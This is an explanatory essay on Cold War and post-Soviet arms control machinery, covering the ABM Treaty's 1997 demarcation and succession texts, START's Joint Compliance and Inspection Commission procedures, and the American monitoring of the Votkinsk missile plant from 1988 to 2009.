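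The statements required the parties to discuss any concerns about a faster system in the SCC but did not settle who would decide if they disagreed. The Clinton administration said this gave Russia no veto, but the Congressional Research Service noted that some Russian observers thought the United States would need Russia's agreement before deploying such a system. Some American arms control analysts objected to the target speed limit of 5 kilometers per second itself. An interceptor's effectiveness would decline gradually above that speed, so a system tested up to the limit could still have a significant capability against a strategic missile.

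A third text, the *Agreement on Confidence-Building Measures* (1997), offered Russia information in place of some of the limits it had wanted. It covered the American THAAD and Navy Theater-Wide systems and the S-300V system held by Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. A party had to give at least ten days' notice of any interceptor launch against a ballistic target, with the planned date and the launch points of the interceptor and the target. Each year it would report the interceptor's dimensions, number of stages and highest demonstrated speed, and an upper bound on the product of the radar's power and antenna area. Demonstrations and visits to tests were voluntary, and the SCC would consider any later amendments.

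The parties also agreed in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement on the Annual Exchange of Information* (1997) to say each year whether they planned certain activities. These included developing land- or air-based interceptors with speeds above 5.5 kilometers per second, developing sea-based interceptors with speeds above 4.5 kilometers per second, and testing against targets with multiple warheads. In 1997 all five parties said they had no such plans. A party could change its answer, but the others could then ask for consultations. Critics in Washington feared that the United States would hold back its programs to avoid those consultations, making the reporting requirement a ban in practice.

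### Five parties in place of two

By this time the SCC also had to settle which states were parties to the treaty. Russia had inherited most of the Soviet missile-defense system, but there were early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and an interceptor test range in Kazakhstan. Russia was also building a new radar in Belarus. If Russia had been the only successor, these sites would have been outside its national territory and unlawful under the treaty's rules on location and on transfers to other states.

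The American government was divided on the answer. The Defense Department reportedly wanted few new parties so that later amendments would be easier, while the State Department wanted to let the former Soviet republics decide. The first proposal was open to any of the republics, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took part in the talks.

The succession memorandum, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, made those four countries and the United States the parties to the treaty. It treated the four countries' combined territory as the treaty had treated the Soviet Union's, so a radar on the outer edge of Belarus was on the permitted periphery. Together the four could have one ABM deployment area and 15 test launchers. They could keep using sites in countries outside the treaty, such as Latvia, if the host consented.

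The memorandum required the SCC's regulations to reflect the parties' "equal legal status" in reaching decisions, and the five parties signed new regulations along with the other texts. The SCC decided by consensus, so the possibility that any of the five governments might now withhold consent was a more realistic worry than the four-to-one vote against the United States that some American critics imagined. John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the three new participants had not complicated the negotiations. There had been some strain, though, at the end of the June 1996 session, when Washington and Moscow agreed on the regulations and the confidence-building measures only after the other three delegations had left Geneva, and then had to seek their assent.

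### How a clarification became a change of substance

In 1993, the administration had described the demarcation talks as an effort to "clarify" the treaty, which would not need the Senate's consent. The texts still resembled clarifications in some ways. The First Agreed Statement says that it does not amend the SCC's 1978 statement or change the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode". Slower systems that met the conditions would not need to be assessed against the older definition.

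Congress had begun to contest this reading before there was a text. Under a 1994 law, no agreement substantively modifying the ABM Treaty would bind the United States without Senate consent, but members had widely differing views of what "substantive" meant, according to the accompanying report. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1996, Congress set its own dividing line at a target speed of 5 kilometers per second and a range of 3,500 kilometers, and required the president to submit any more restrictive agreement to the Senate.

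The administration conceded in 1996 that the agreement on slower systems would be a substantive change, but it still hoped to avoid a two-thirds vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration argued that a majority of both houses could approve such a change, even in advance, and that Congress had effectively done so by writing the same figures into law. Opponents replied that the figures were only part of the agreement. In March 1997 the administration promised to submit both agreed statements to the Senate.

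The dispute over succession followed a similar course, with less obvious justification. The administration argued that the memorandum did not change the treaty's limits, and that presidents had long recognized successor states without asking the Senate. Members of Congress answered that the memorandum gave rights and obligations to states that had not had them, and changed the territory the treaty covered. Yet the Senate had not asked to review the succession arrangements for the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. It probably treated the ABM Treaty differently because many senators wanted to end that treaty, and a debate on its new parties would let them reopen the whole subject. Others supported the treaty but wanted to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

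The Senate forced the administration to give way by attaching a condition to an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Clinton could not complete ratification of that agreement unless he promised to submit the succession memorandum, and he lacked the votes to remove the condition.

On the demarcation texts, the Senate had the better legal argument. The Second Agreed Statement added a written ban on space-based theater interceptors. The administration maintained that the treaty's existing ban on space-based ABM components already covered them, since an orbiting interceptor that could hit a theater missile could hit a strategic one more easily. Even if that was right, the statement would have turned an inference into an explicit obligation, at Russia's request, which is a more substantive change than agreeing when a demolished launcher stops counting.

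### What became of the texts

The agreed statements could enter into force only with the succession memorandum, which needed approval by all five governments. The confidence-building agreement could enter into force only with the statements. Provisions that few people opposed, such as notice of test launches, therefore depended on provisions that many senators wanted to defeat.

Clinton said he would send the package to the Senate after Russia's parliament approved the START II treaty on offensive weapons. The Duma approved it in April 2000 on the condition that Washington ratify the 1997 texts, but Clinton never submitted them, because he feared losing the vote (Woolf 2005, *Nuclear Arms Control*). His administration had meanwhile declared that the United States and Russia were "clearly" parties to the ABM Treaty, without settling whether the other three states were.

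By then the larger dispute was over defending the whole United States, which the treaty prohibited and which no agreed line between theater and strategic defenses could permit. The Clinton administration sought amendments to allow a limited national defense. George W. Bush proposed that the two countries set the treaty aside, and Russia refused. On December 13, 2001, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, and it did so on June 13, 2002. The 1997 texts had never entered into force. Russia responded to the withdrawal by announcing that it would no longer abide by START II.

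The governments arguably asked the SCC to settle a political question. The speed of a target missile is a technical quantity, but the choice between 3 and 5 kilometers per second depended on how much American defense Russia would tolerate. The delegations could not make that choice, and the main advances came from the presidents in May 1995 and March 1997. The American fact sheet *Second Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) describes the text on faster systems as codifying what Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in Helsinki.

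One could also argue that the SCC did its job and that ratification politics blocked the result. In under four years the commission produced detailed texts acceptable to five governments, including two whose positions had started far apart. Once it had instructions from Helsinki, it finished in only five months. The package then stalled in the Senate, which had other reasons to oppose the treaty, and in the Duma, which was using its own vote as leverage.

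The second reading is more persuasive about the drafting than about the outcome. The SCC could write clear rules for slower systems, where the two governments' interests overlapped. For faster systems, it recorded a compromise that left each side to judge its own compliance, and Senate approval would not have resolved their disagreement over those systems. A better text could not have won over senators who wanted no ABM Treaty at all. Ratifying the package might have kept START II alive for a time, but the Bush administration objected to the ABM Treaty's ban on a national missile defense, which the SCC had no power to lift.

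## How START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission changed inspection practice

START's on-site inspections gave the JCIC far more small questions to settle than the SCC had. Inspectors compared what they found with the declared numbers, confirmed that missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty counted, and checked the destruction of missiles and bombers. They also continuously monitored a missile plant at Votkinsk, Russia. Each kind of inspection had its own rules on notice, equipment, measurement and escorts.

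The JCIC began changing START's rules before anyone had used them. Its protocol applied provisionally from the day the presidents signed the treaty in July 1991, but START did not enter into force until December 1994. By October 1993, the commission's numbered agreements had reached No. 13.

### Calling and running a session

The SCC had to meet at least twice a year, but the JCIC met when a party asked. Under the protocol published by the State Department, a request had to list the questions the party meant to raise, name the head of its delegation, and propose a date and place. The other side had 14 days to answer with the same information. One question was enough to justify a session, which had to open within 30 days of the proposed date. In practice the JCIC also met about twice a year. Its twelfth session closed in December 1995 and its twenty-fourth in March 2002, according to the US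 State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002).

Either side could add questions until the session opened. After that, discussing a new question required agreement, and the delegations then had to allow time to prepare and to bring in other people. This rule meant that neither delegation had to respond on a subject without having brought experts on it. Commissioners could clear up questions between sessions in writing, and a session could go ahead without the commissioners if each side sent someone else to lead.

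Special sessions, held for urgent compliance concerns, had tighter deadlines. The party under suspicion could delay the opening by at most ten days, and asking for more information didn't extend that limit. A session could last no longer than 30 days, and the parties could cancel it if they agreed beforehand on a site visit or another solution. These deadlines limited stalling, but the protocol had no provision for a session that reached its thirtieth day without resolving the concern.

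The commission recorded its results in equally authentic English and Russian texts, which created some extra work. For example, one correction in Agreement 2 replaced the Russian word *lyuboye* with *kakoye-libo*, although English would usually render both as "any".

### From two parties to five

The protocol was written for two parties. The first joint statement, dated December 19, 1991, consists of matching papers from the American and Soviet delegations, and the Soviet Union dissolved a week later. After the four successor states joined START through a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, the commission had to adapt its rules. It did so on October 23, 1992, with the text in the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*.

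The new rules, which also appear separately in the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol*, kept two sides, the United States and the four former Soviet republics. The United States could call a special session about any of the republics, and any of them could call one about the United States, but the republics couldn't call one about each other. A republic could let another speak for it at a session if it told the other parties in advance on which subjects and for how long.

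The harder problem was consent. Small foreign ministries would not always send someone to Geneva to discuss cargo inventories, but an agreement had to bind all five parties. The annex solved this as follows:

1. At least two parties signed, one of which had to be the United States.
2. The United States sent the text to the parties that had not signed.
3. Each of those had 30 days to accept by diplomatic note or to send a note explaining its objections.
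4. A party that objected had to attend the next session, unless the others had resolved its objection by then.
5. A party that did not reply within the 30 days had consented by its silence.
6. The agreement entered into force once all five had consented.

Any signatory could exempt a particular agreement from the rule on silence, but it had to give its reasons before the session ended. For example, the agreement might work only with an absent party's active help. Signatories that wanted to start immediately could agree to observe a text temporarily, provided it did not alter rights and obligations under the treaty.

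This arrangement made agreements easier to conclude, but any of the five parties could still block a text if it objected in writing within a month and then sent a delegation to discuss it. The SCC would have benefited from such a rule in June 1996, when the United States and Russia had to seek the consent of three delegations that had already gone home.

An absent party's silence might still commit it to work it had never discussed. The five delegations addressed this concern on the same day in Joint Statement 2, published in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. A party bound by its silence did not have to carry out the practical activities in the agreement, and was not responsible if the signatories failed to do so. The exemption applied "in the circumstances existing at the time of signature", so a party whose circumstances changed could presumably lose it.

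The commission used the procedure often, and not only to spare the smaller states. In October 1993 the United States and Ukraine initialed a joint statement on equipment for monitoring a missile plant at Pavlograd, and Russia was among the parties that consented afterward. The commission was still using the procedure about six weeks before START expired. On October 21, 2009, American and Russian representatives signed Agreement 56, on ending the monitoring at Votkinsk, and left the other three governments to consent under the 1992 rules. The agreement appears in a diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009).

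### Sorting changes by weight

The JCIC used four main forms of text.

| Form | How the parties adopted it | Main use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Signature | Replacing or adding to the text of a protocol | Agreement 7, on the first stages of submarine missiles |
| Joint statement | Initials | Recording how a provision applies | Joint Statement 29, on SS-24 missiles with an extra part attached |
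| "S" joint statement | Initials, usually with a classified site diagram | Moving the boundary of one site | S-1, on the Teykovo base |
| Coordinated plenary statement | Matching statements by the delegations concerned | Closing a particular case or explaining an earlier text | The Nenoksa test range |

Most agreements changed very little. Agreement 4 limits the equipment and supplies that one flight can carry to 3,000 kilograms for each monitored plant. Agreement 5 requires the inspecting Party to send an inventory of such cargo ten days ahead. Both let the commission agree to different figures without rewriting the protocol again. Agreement 8 lets each country change the routes for inspection flights over its territory by giving 30 days' notice, so the commission no longer had to consider route changes.

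Agreement 2 is called "corrections", and much of it does correct numbers and translations, but it also added a paragraph exempting silo launchers used for training from inspection. Joint Statement 3, adopted the same day, describes this as one of the few exceptions to the rule that inspectors could look at anything inside a site's declared boundary. The exemption probably did little harm, because the launchers were for training. Still, the delegations had removed a category of structure from inspection and called it a correction, which supports the critics who wanted someone outside the commission to check which changes counted as technical.

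Joint statements were less formal than agreements but could be just as binding. Under Joint Statement 5, a government that initialed a statement recording an agreement consented to be bound by it, and absent governments had the same 30 days to respond.

Even the least formal instrument could set out a complete procedure. In a coordinated plenary statement of May 1996, the parties accepted a way of putting Russia's liquid-fueled submarine missiles out of use. Crews removed parts of the guidance system, drained and neutralized the fuel tanks, and drilled two holes through the main engine nozzle. They then left the airframes in the open for at least 60 days, where satellites could see them. The SCC had put similar instructions in a signed protocol. The JCIC seems to have chosen the form mainly according to whether the treaty's wording had to change, and less according to the procedure's practical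 importance.

### Measuring missile stages

Inspectors identified missiles largely by measuring them. START left the procedure for one measurement unfinished, an additional check on the first stages of Soviet-built submarine missiles, and the JCIC supplied it in Agreement 7 of April 14, 1993. This was one of the technical changes that the State Department cited in 2010.

The difficulty was that inspectors could not measure a first stage separately while it was part of an assembled missile. Russia therefore had to show each of four missile types, the SS-N-8, SS-N-18, SS-N-20 and SS-N-23, the first time it eliminated a missile of that type. The agreement gave Russia two options. It could display a complete missile beside a separate first stage of the same type, or it could take the missile apart during the visit. In the second case, the exhibition went like this:

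1. Russia gave at least 30 days' notice of the missile type, place and date.
2. The American inspectors examined and measured the missile to confirm its type. If Russia had already removed parts and this made the missile hard to identify, they could measure the parts too.
3. The inspectors checked the room where Russian technicians would separate the first stage, to make sure that it did not already contain another one.
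4. The technicians cut the missile apart with its own explosive devices, out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watched every exit.
5. The inspectors measured the length and diameter of the stage. A Russian escort photographed it with a Russian camera, or with the inspectors' camera if there was any doubt.

Because the room and its exits were guarded, the inspectors could be confident that the stage they measured came from the missile they had identified, even though Russia did not have to let them watch the separation.

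Under Joint Statement 9, initialed the same day, Russia had to hold each exhibition only once, provided that the United States confirmed the missile's type and the measurements matched the data Russia had declared. If the measurements did not match, Russia could not claim that holding the exhibition had met its obligation.

A later joint statement developed out of problems in the field. Ukraine was eliminating SS-24 missiles, which had a coupling device that connected them to their launch canisters. The device covered the main engine nozzle, and a missile with the device attached did not match the length in the treaty's database. At the end of the June 1997 session, the delegations had a joint draft but no final text, and the American delegation urged Ukraine to let inspectors use the draft in the meantime.

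The commission completed Joint Statement 29 nine months later, on March 17, 1998. Under it, Ukraine would declare the length of the missile with the device attached, 19.3 meters, and the corresponding lengths of the first stage, and would supply photographs. Inspectors could check the declared figure the first time they found a missile in that condition, then use it to identify others. The commission had handled missing nozzles and a missing front portion in much the same way, by adding a footnote to the database and allowing one check of the new number.

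### Redrawing site boundaries

Nearly everything within the boundary on a site diagram was open to inspection, so moving the boundary changed what inspectors could see. In December 1995 the parties agreed in a coordinated plenary statement to record boundary changes in a separate series of joint statements, numbered with the prefix "S".

S-1, a three-paragraph statement dated May 8, 1996, is the first in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002). It redraws the boundary of the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a Russian base for road-mobile missiles, to match an attached diagram, which is classified. Inspectors lose access to the areas outside the new boundary unless those areas fall within the boundary of another inspection site. The change takes effect on the latest of three dates: the date Russia named in a notification, the date it sent the notification,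 or the date the statement entered into force. Russia therefore could not shrink the inspection area before all five parties had consented.

The second paragraph is a revision, which the parties made through Joint Statement 27 on June 17, 1997. The nine boundary changes they initialed that day, S-2 to S-10, use a nearly identical sentence, so the parties were evidently bringing the first case into line with what had become a standard form.

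The exception in that paragraph had practical effects at Pavlograd. Ukraine wanted to take some buildings out of a facility subject to START's suspect-site inspections. It stated in an annex to S-9 that the buildings would remain part of the neighboring facility for destroying missiles, where inspectors could still enter them.

### What the June 1997 session produced

These boundary changes came from the JCIC's fifteenth session, held from May 14 to June 18, 1997. The official announcement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *START I Commission Agrees New Implementation Arrangements* (1997), mentions "several" joint statements and one agreement. The journal added that the parties had reportedly signed 13 documents, most of them reducing the area open to inspection at sites certified free of nuclear weapons and related equipment.

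The reported total is plausible, since Joint Statement 27, the nine boundary changes and the agreement make 11. But the delegations had less to negotiate than the total suggests, because the boundary changes followed one pattern and differed mainly in their diagrams. Six of the changes applied to American sites, including the missile bases at Malmstrom, Grand Forks and Ellsworth. Two applied to Pavlograd and one to the Russian air base at Ryazan.

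The dates on the diagrams give a better idea of how long approvals took. The new American diagrams date from March 1996, the Ukrainian ones from July 1996 and the one for Ryazan from October 1995. If each country submitted its diagram soon after drawing it, the commission took between 10 and 20 months to approve mostly routine changes. Part of the delay may have come from waiting for the next session or saving up similar requests to approve together.

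The commission's work slowed over time. It had reached Agreement 44 by December 2000, an average of more than five agreements a year since October 1992, but it took nearly nine more years to conclude the next 12. By 2000 it had probably solved most of the problems that came from applying new rules for the first time, but one can't rule out from these numbers alone that the parties had become less able to agree.

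### One visit to Nenoksa

Some boundary disputes needed a solution specific to the site. Russia had removed land from its test range for submarine-launched missiles at Nenoksa and declared that land a separate space launch facility. The revised site diagram was dated December 5, 1994, but the United States did not accept it until March 8, 2000.

The US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000) sets out the solution in two sentences. The United States accepted the diagram and understood that Russia would let American inspectors enter the removed land once, during their next data update inspection at the test range. Only those two countries issued the statement. The Americans could see what was on the land, Russia avoided a permanent right of inspection there, and neither had to concede anything about future cases.

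In another coordinated statement that day, meant to prevent similar confusion, the parties agreed that the commission's earlier rules on changing a facility's function applied only to whole facilities. A country that wanted to use part of a facility for something else had to remove that part through the boundary procedure and declare it as a new facility or as part of another one.

### What applied when there was no agreement

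The commission's slowness mattered less when the treaty provided an interim rule. For example, until the JCIC decided whether the 40 percent rule applied to a missile with a fundamentally new front section, START counted that missile at the highest number of reentry vehicles flight-tested.

The effect of this default depends on how the two counts compare. The treaty text in Equipo Nizkor's *START I* always requires a new type to count for at least the highest number tested. Where the 40 percent rule applies, there is also a minimum. To find it, one takes 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divides by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and rounds down. The count is then whichever is higher:

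- without agreement: *tested number*
- if the 40 percent rule applies: the larger of *tested number* and *calculated minimum*

Suppose a missile had a throw-weight of 1,500 kilograms, its lightest reentry vehicle weighed 125 kilograms, and its owner had tested it with two reentry vehicles. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 600 kilograms. Dividing that by 125 gives 4.8, which rounds down to a minimum of four warheads. Without an agreement, each missile would count as two warheads, so fifty missiles would use up 100 of the 6,000 warheads that START allowed each side, instead of 200.

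The default would therefore give the owner a count equal to or lower than the one under the 40 percent rule. The treaty's drafters did not explain which side they meant to pressure, but judging by the arithmetic, the other side had more reason to seek an agreement, because the owner could wait. If the owner had already tested the missile with four or more reentry vehicles, the default and the rule would give the same count, and neither side would gain by settling.

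Two other provisions limited how far the owner could exploit this. Each side could have only two such missile types during the life of the treaty. Tests also counted simulated releases of reentry vehicles as well as actual ones, so the owner couldn't rehearse with a larger load and claim the smaller number.

Joint Statement 17, of October 1994, instead required the country that wanted a change to persuade the others. A country could generally change what a facility was for. But if the change would raise the size criteria for inspections, so that inspectors would look only at larger objects than before, the country had to wait until the JCIC had agreed on inspection procedures. In any procedure that needs consensus, it matters which arrangement applies until the parties agree, because a party that can accept that arrangement has little reason to hurry.

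### Disagreements the parties worked around

When the delegations could not agree on what the treaty required, they sometimes agreed on what to do and left the legal question open. Several of their plenary statements include the phrase "without prejudice" to keep that question open.

One such dispute concerned Peacekeeper, an American missile that START classed as a type for mobile launchers, although the United States had never deployed it on one. The United States stored Peacekeeper in separate stages, and START counted the first stage of such a missile as the missile, so the United States held that the elimination rules applied only to that stage. Russia insisted that both countries had to eliminate mobile missiles completely. In December 2000 the parties signed Agreement 44, which allowed them to agree on eliminating such missiles in phases. Ukraine needed the agreement for its SS-24s.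 The American and Russian representatives then read out their opposing views on Peacekeeper. The agreement could proceed because the dispute did not affect Ukraine's missiles.

In other cases the compromise concerned inspections directly:

- **Mobile launchers without shelters.** Russia had run short of money to finish the structures for nine SS-25 launchers at each of two bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola, and kept the launchers in maintenance buildings. In August 2000 the United States agreed to inspect them there by a method Russia had proposed 13 months earlier. It planned a review after about two years and said it would stop if Russia did the same elsewhere.
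- **Launch canisters on mobile launchers.** The two countries disagreed about inspectors' rights to measure a canister while it was on its launcher. Under a coordinated statement of March 2002, the United States would measure one SS-25 canister on a road-mobile launcher each year, and one for each variant and new type of mobile missile. Russia would permit this and provide photographs.
- **Warheads on Minuteman III.** Russian inspectors objected to the way the United States presented these missiles, including its use of covers. The United States maintained that it was complying but let them see more of the front section.

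Such arrangements could be fragile. In July 1999 the United States said it would tolerate up to 20 mobile launchers with training missiles at Russia's Plesetsk test range, although it thought the treaty prohibited them there. It withdrew the statement a year later.

The published plenary statements end in March 2002, more than seven years before START expired in December 2009. They show that the parties had reserved their positions on Peacekeeper and on measuring canisters, but not whether either dispute was still open when the treaty expired.

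## Monitoring equipment at the Votkinsk missile plant

From 1988 to 2009, the United States kept monitoring equipment outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, a Soviet and later Russian town near the Ural Mountains. Most inspectors under START took their instruments home, but this equipment stayed in place and the people who ran it lived next door. The two sides had to agree on what the equipment could measure, who could examine it, when it was ready for use and what would happen to it when monitoring ended.

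### Telling two missiles apart

The monitoring began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for at least three years and at most 13, according to an official history on the FAS website. In July 1988, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors arrived at the Hercules rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

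The Soviet inspectors at Magna had a simpler job than the Americans at Votkinsk. They used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether a large load exceeded the dimensions of the first stage of a Pershing II, a banned American missile, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019), a chapter of that history. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty also banned, and still produced the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 was essentially a variation of the SS-20, and it left the factory in a closed canister inside a railcar. American officials wanted to be sure that no canister contained an SS-20. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but nobody could count the stages from outside the canister.

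The Americans lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres and had to request permission a day ahead to leave it. They worked 12-hour shifts, watching the traffic out of the plant. By June 1989 they had traffic lights, gates, closed-circuit television and infrared profilers for trucks and railcars. None of this equipment could show what was inside a canister. Until an X-ray machine was ready, they measured canisters by hand and could choose eight a year to open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). They checked the other canisters only from the outside.

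### The rules agreed in Geneva

The INF Treaty's consultative commission, the Special Verification Commission, first met in Geneva in June 1988. Its job was to resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", a phrase that reappeared in the later treaties. Problems at the two plants took up much of its first 18 months. The site commanders first tried to solve them locally, then referred them to their governments, which took them to the commission. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna, Utah, so the American commanders visited Magna on trips home to see for themselves.

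On December 21, 1989, the American and Soviet ambassadors, Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov, signed a Memorandum of Agreement that covered almost every aspect of monitoring the plants. It defined how inspectors would patrol the perimeter and measure missiles, and set requirements and installation procedures for the X-ray machine. It also let Soviet inspectors at Magna inspect shorter loads by reducing the minimum length from 3.68 meters to 3.25.

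The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed the inspecting Party to replace its monitoring equipment only with "new agreed equipment". At the point of entry, the host might object that an instrument was not on the agreed list or could do something unrelated to inspection. The head of the inspection team could then argue for it, but if the escort remained unconvinced, the instrument did not go to the site, at least until someone more senior intervened. Both team leaders recorded their views in writing and sent them to their governments.

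### Building the X-ray machine

The Americans called their X-ray system CargoScan. Inside a building, a cable pulled the railcar between an X-ray source and a detector, and American inspectors used the image to determine the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. They were to scan a missile only if Soviet officials had declared that it exceeded a certain length and the inspectors had confirmed this. The United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational without CargoScan.

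It took far longer to install than the rest of the equipment. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that complex American monitoring instruments had caused delays, and that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill". According to the history on the FAS website, these steps remained that month:

1. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents.
2. Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings.
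3. The United States had to deliver the equipment and test its operation and safety.
4. Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures before scanning could begin.

The modules were in place by mid-November, and Soviet officials agreed that the final installation could go ahead. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready.

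### What left the plant in March 1990

In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and said that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorized him to use the machine, but the Soviets disagreed.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it by hand and Peterson asked to scan it, but the Soviets would not move it to the scanner. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in another building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while their governments conferred. It stayed there until the evening of March 9, when plant officials announced that it was leaving and that more railcars would follow without a scan.

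Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Americans shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. That missile left unscanned, as did two more later that day. Those two were only measured by hand, the kind of check that CargoScan was supposed to improve on.

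Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Lifflander writes that Washington classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity", not a violation. He also says the inspection team had full authority to make decisions, although the dispute quickly went to senior officials in both capitals.

### What the host feared

The Soviet Union was letting a foreign government X-ray one of its newest nuclear missiles, and Lifflander recalls worries about how a powerful X-ray might affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the image might reveal. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviets wanted to make sure the machine did not photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, and that they said some technical features did not match the description in the memorandum. The newspaper's dates differ from those in the official history,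 but its account agrees with Lifflander's that the Soviets worried about the image revealing too much.

The memorandum already limited the purpose of a scan, but an image can contain much more than a length and a diameter, and anyone who kept the tape could study the rest later. The Soviet questions about tape storage and joint operation make sense as attempts to control what the Americans could record and take away, although they could also have been a way to gain time.

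Both governments were under other pressures. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. The Soviet Defense Ministry was fining the Votkinsk factory for late deliveries. Soviet officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would contribute.

To break the deadlock, the governments sent experts to the plant. George Look, who represented the secretary of defense at the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry led the Soviets. After five days with the machine and its operators, they agreed on technical and operational changes. The history on the FAS website, which gives the American agency's view of its own equipment, describes these changes as answering the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan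 could do under the memorandum, but it does not list them. The Soviets did accept the machine, and by the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles under the new procedures.

The commission had spent a year and a half on the rules without clearly settling who could declare CargoScan ready. Peterson relied on the memorandum, which authorized the machine. The Soviets could point to the last of the approvals outstanding in 1989, their own consent to the equipment and operating procedures. Their position was stronger than the American protest suggests, though they had raised their objections very late. In the meantime, inspectors kept using the old method, which let the factory resume deliveries and gave the Soviets less reason to hurry than the Americans.

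### The equipment list under START

START also permitted the SS-25, but it gave the United States the right to monitor the plant to confirm how many missiles for mobile launchers it produced. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001, after the full 13 years, while monitoring under START continued. The Special Verification Commission arranged the end of INF monitoring at a session in December 2000, and International Information Programs, a US government information service, published the joint statement from that session.

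In the JCIC, the parties settled the equipment question before START took effect. Joint Statement 10, of April 14, 1993, accepted two documents that the United States had supplied six months earlier, on October 15, 1992. The text, published by the US State Department, gives each document a different function:

| American document | What it contained | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for use at Votkinsk when monitoring began | A list of items, with manufacturer and model | The list met the American duty to tell Russia what it would use |
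| Technical specifications for continuous monitoring equipment | The specifications of the types of equipment that START allowed | These were the specifications for the items on the list |

Joint Statement 10 is only a few paragraphs long and names no device, so the details are all in the American documents. The statement did not oblige the United States to bring every item on the list or excuse it from supplying the further documentation that START's inspection rules required. Steiner initialed the statement for the United States. The State Department's copy names Gennadiy Shabannikov as the Russian who initialed it, while the Federation of American Scientists' copy names Strel'tsov, who had signed the 1989 memorandum with Steiner. The other three parties still had to consent under the JCIC's rules for absent governments.

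Even after the parties had agreed on the equipment's specifications, Joint Statement 4 allowed Russia, as host, to inspect incoming cargo at the point of entry, the airport near Votkinsk or the monitoring site. The parties expected inspections normally to take place at the site, where Russia's specialists would presumably be. A special cargo flight required at least 20 days' notice, which had to include the approximate number, weight and size of the large units on board.

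The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* also gave the monitors' living quarters and offices the same protection as diplomatic premises, except for offices in the operations center. This exception did not by itself allow Russian officials to enter the center and open the equipment. Russia had more control over the resident monitors than over visiting inspectors. It could reject a proposed monitor simply as unacceptable, but it could reject an inspector only because of a criminal indictment, a conviction or an earlier expulsion.

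Joint Statement 10 has no separate procedure for replacing equipment. Because the list identified manufacturers and models, and its title referred to the beginning of monitoring, a substantially different device would presumably have needed a new entry and agreed specifications, and could not have been installed as routine maintenance. The commission could also change the treaty's own equipment lists. A note in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* attributes one revision of the instruments for visiting inspectors to JCIC Agreement 40.

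### Closing the site in 2009

In October 2009, weeks before START expired, American and Russian representatives signed Agreement 56 at the US mission in Geneva, where the two countries were negotiating the treaty's successor. The agreement added an annex to START's inspection rules, setting out how the Americans would leave Votkinsk. Its text is dated October 20, but the cable published by Scoop dates the signing to October 21.

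The monitors had to hand over a final monthly report, stop work and leave Russia by the day the treaty expired. With their Russian escort, they would sort everything on the site into three lists: American property to take home, American property to give to Russia, and buildings to return. Soviet engineers had put up the buildings in the first years of the INF Treaty. The Americans had named the three residences after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln, and their headquarters after Roosevelt.

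Russian escorts and technical experts could also examine the equipment while the Americans were dismantling and packing it for removal, and the monitors could be present. Equipment under a "dual key" system, which presumably meant that neither side could open it alone, had to go back to the United States unless the team leader and the escort agreed otherwise. The agreement does not identify this equipment, so it is unclear from the text whether the CargoScan settlement included such controls.

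On October 20, the United States and Russia sent the text to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which still had to consent, and agreed to observe it in the meantime. If the three governments did not respond within the usual 30 days, the agreement would enter into force only about two weeks before START expired. Belarus mattered most in practice because trucks carrying the equipment had to cross and leave its territory before the treaty ended. Letters on ground transport from 2002 and 2005 already provided for those journeys.

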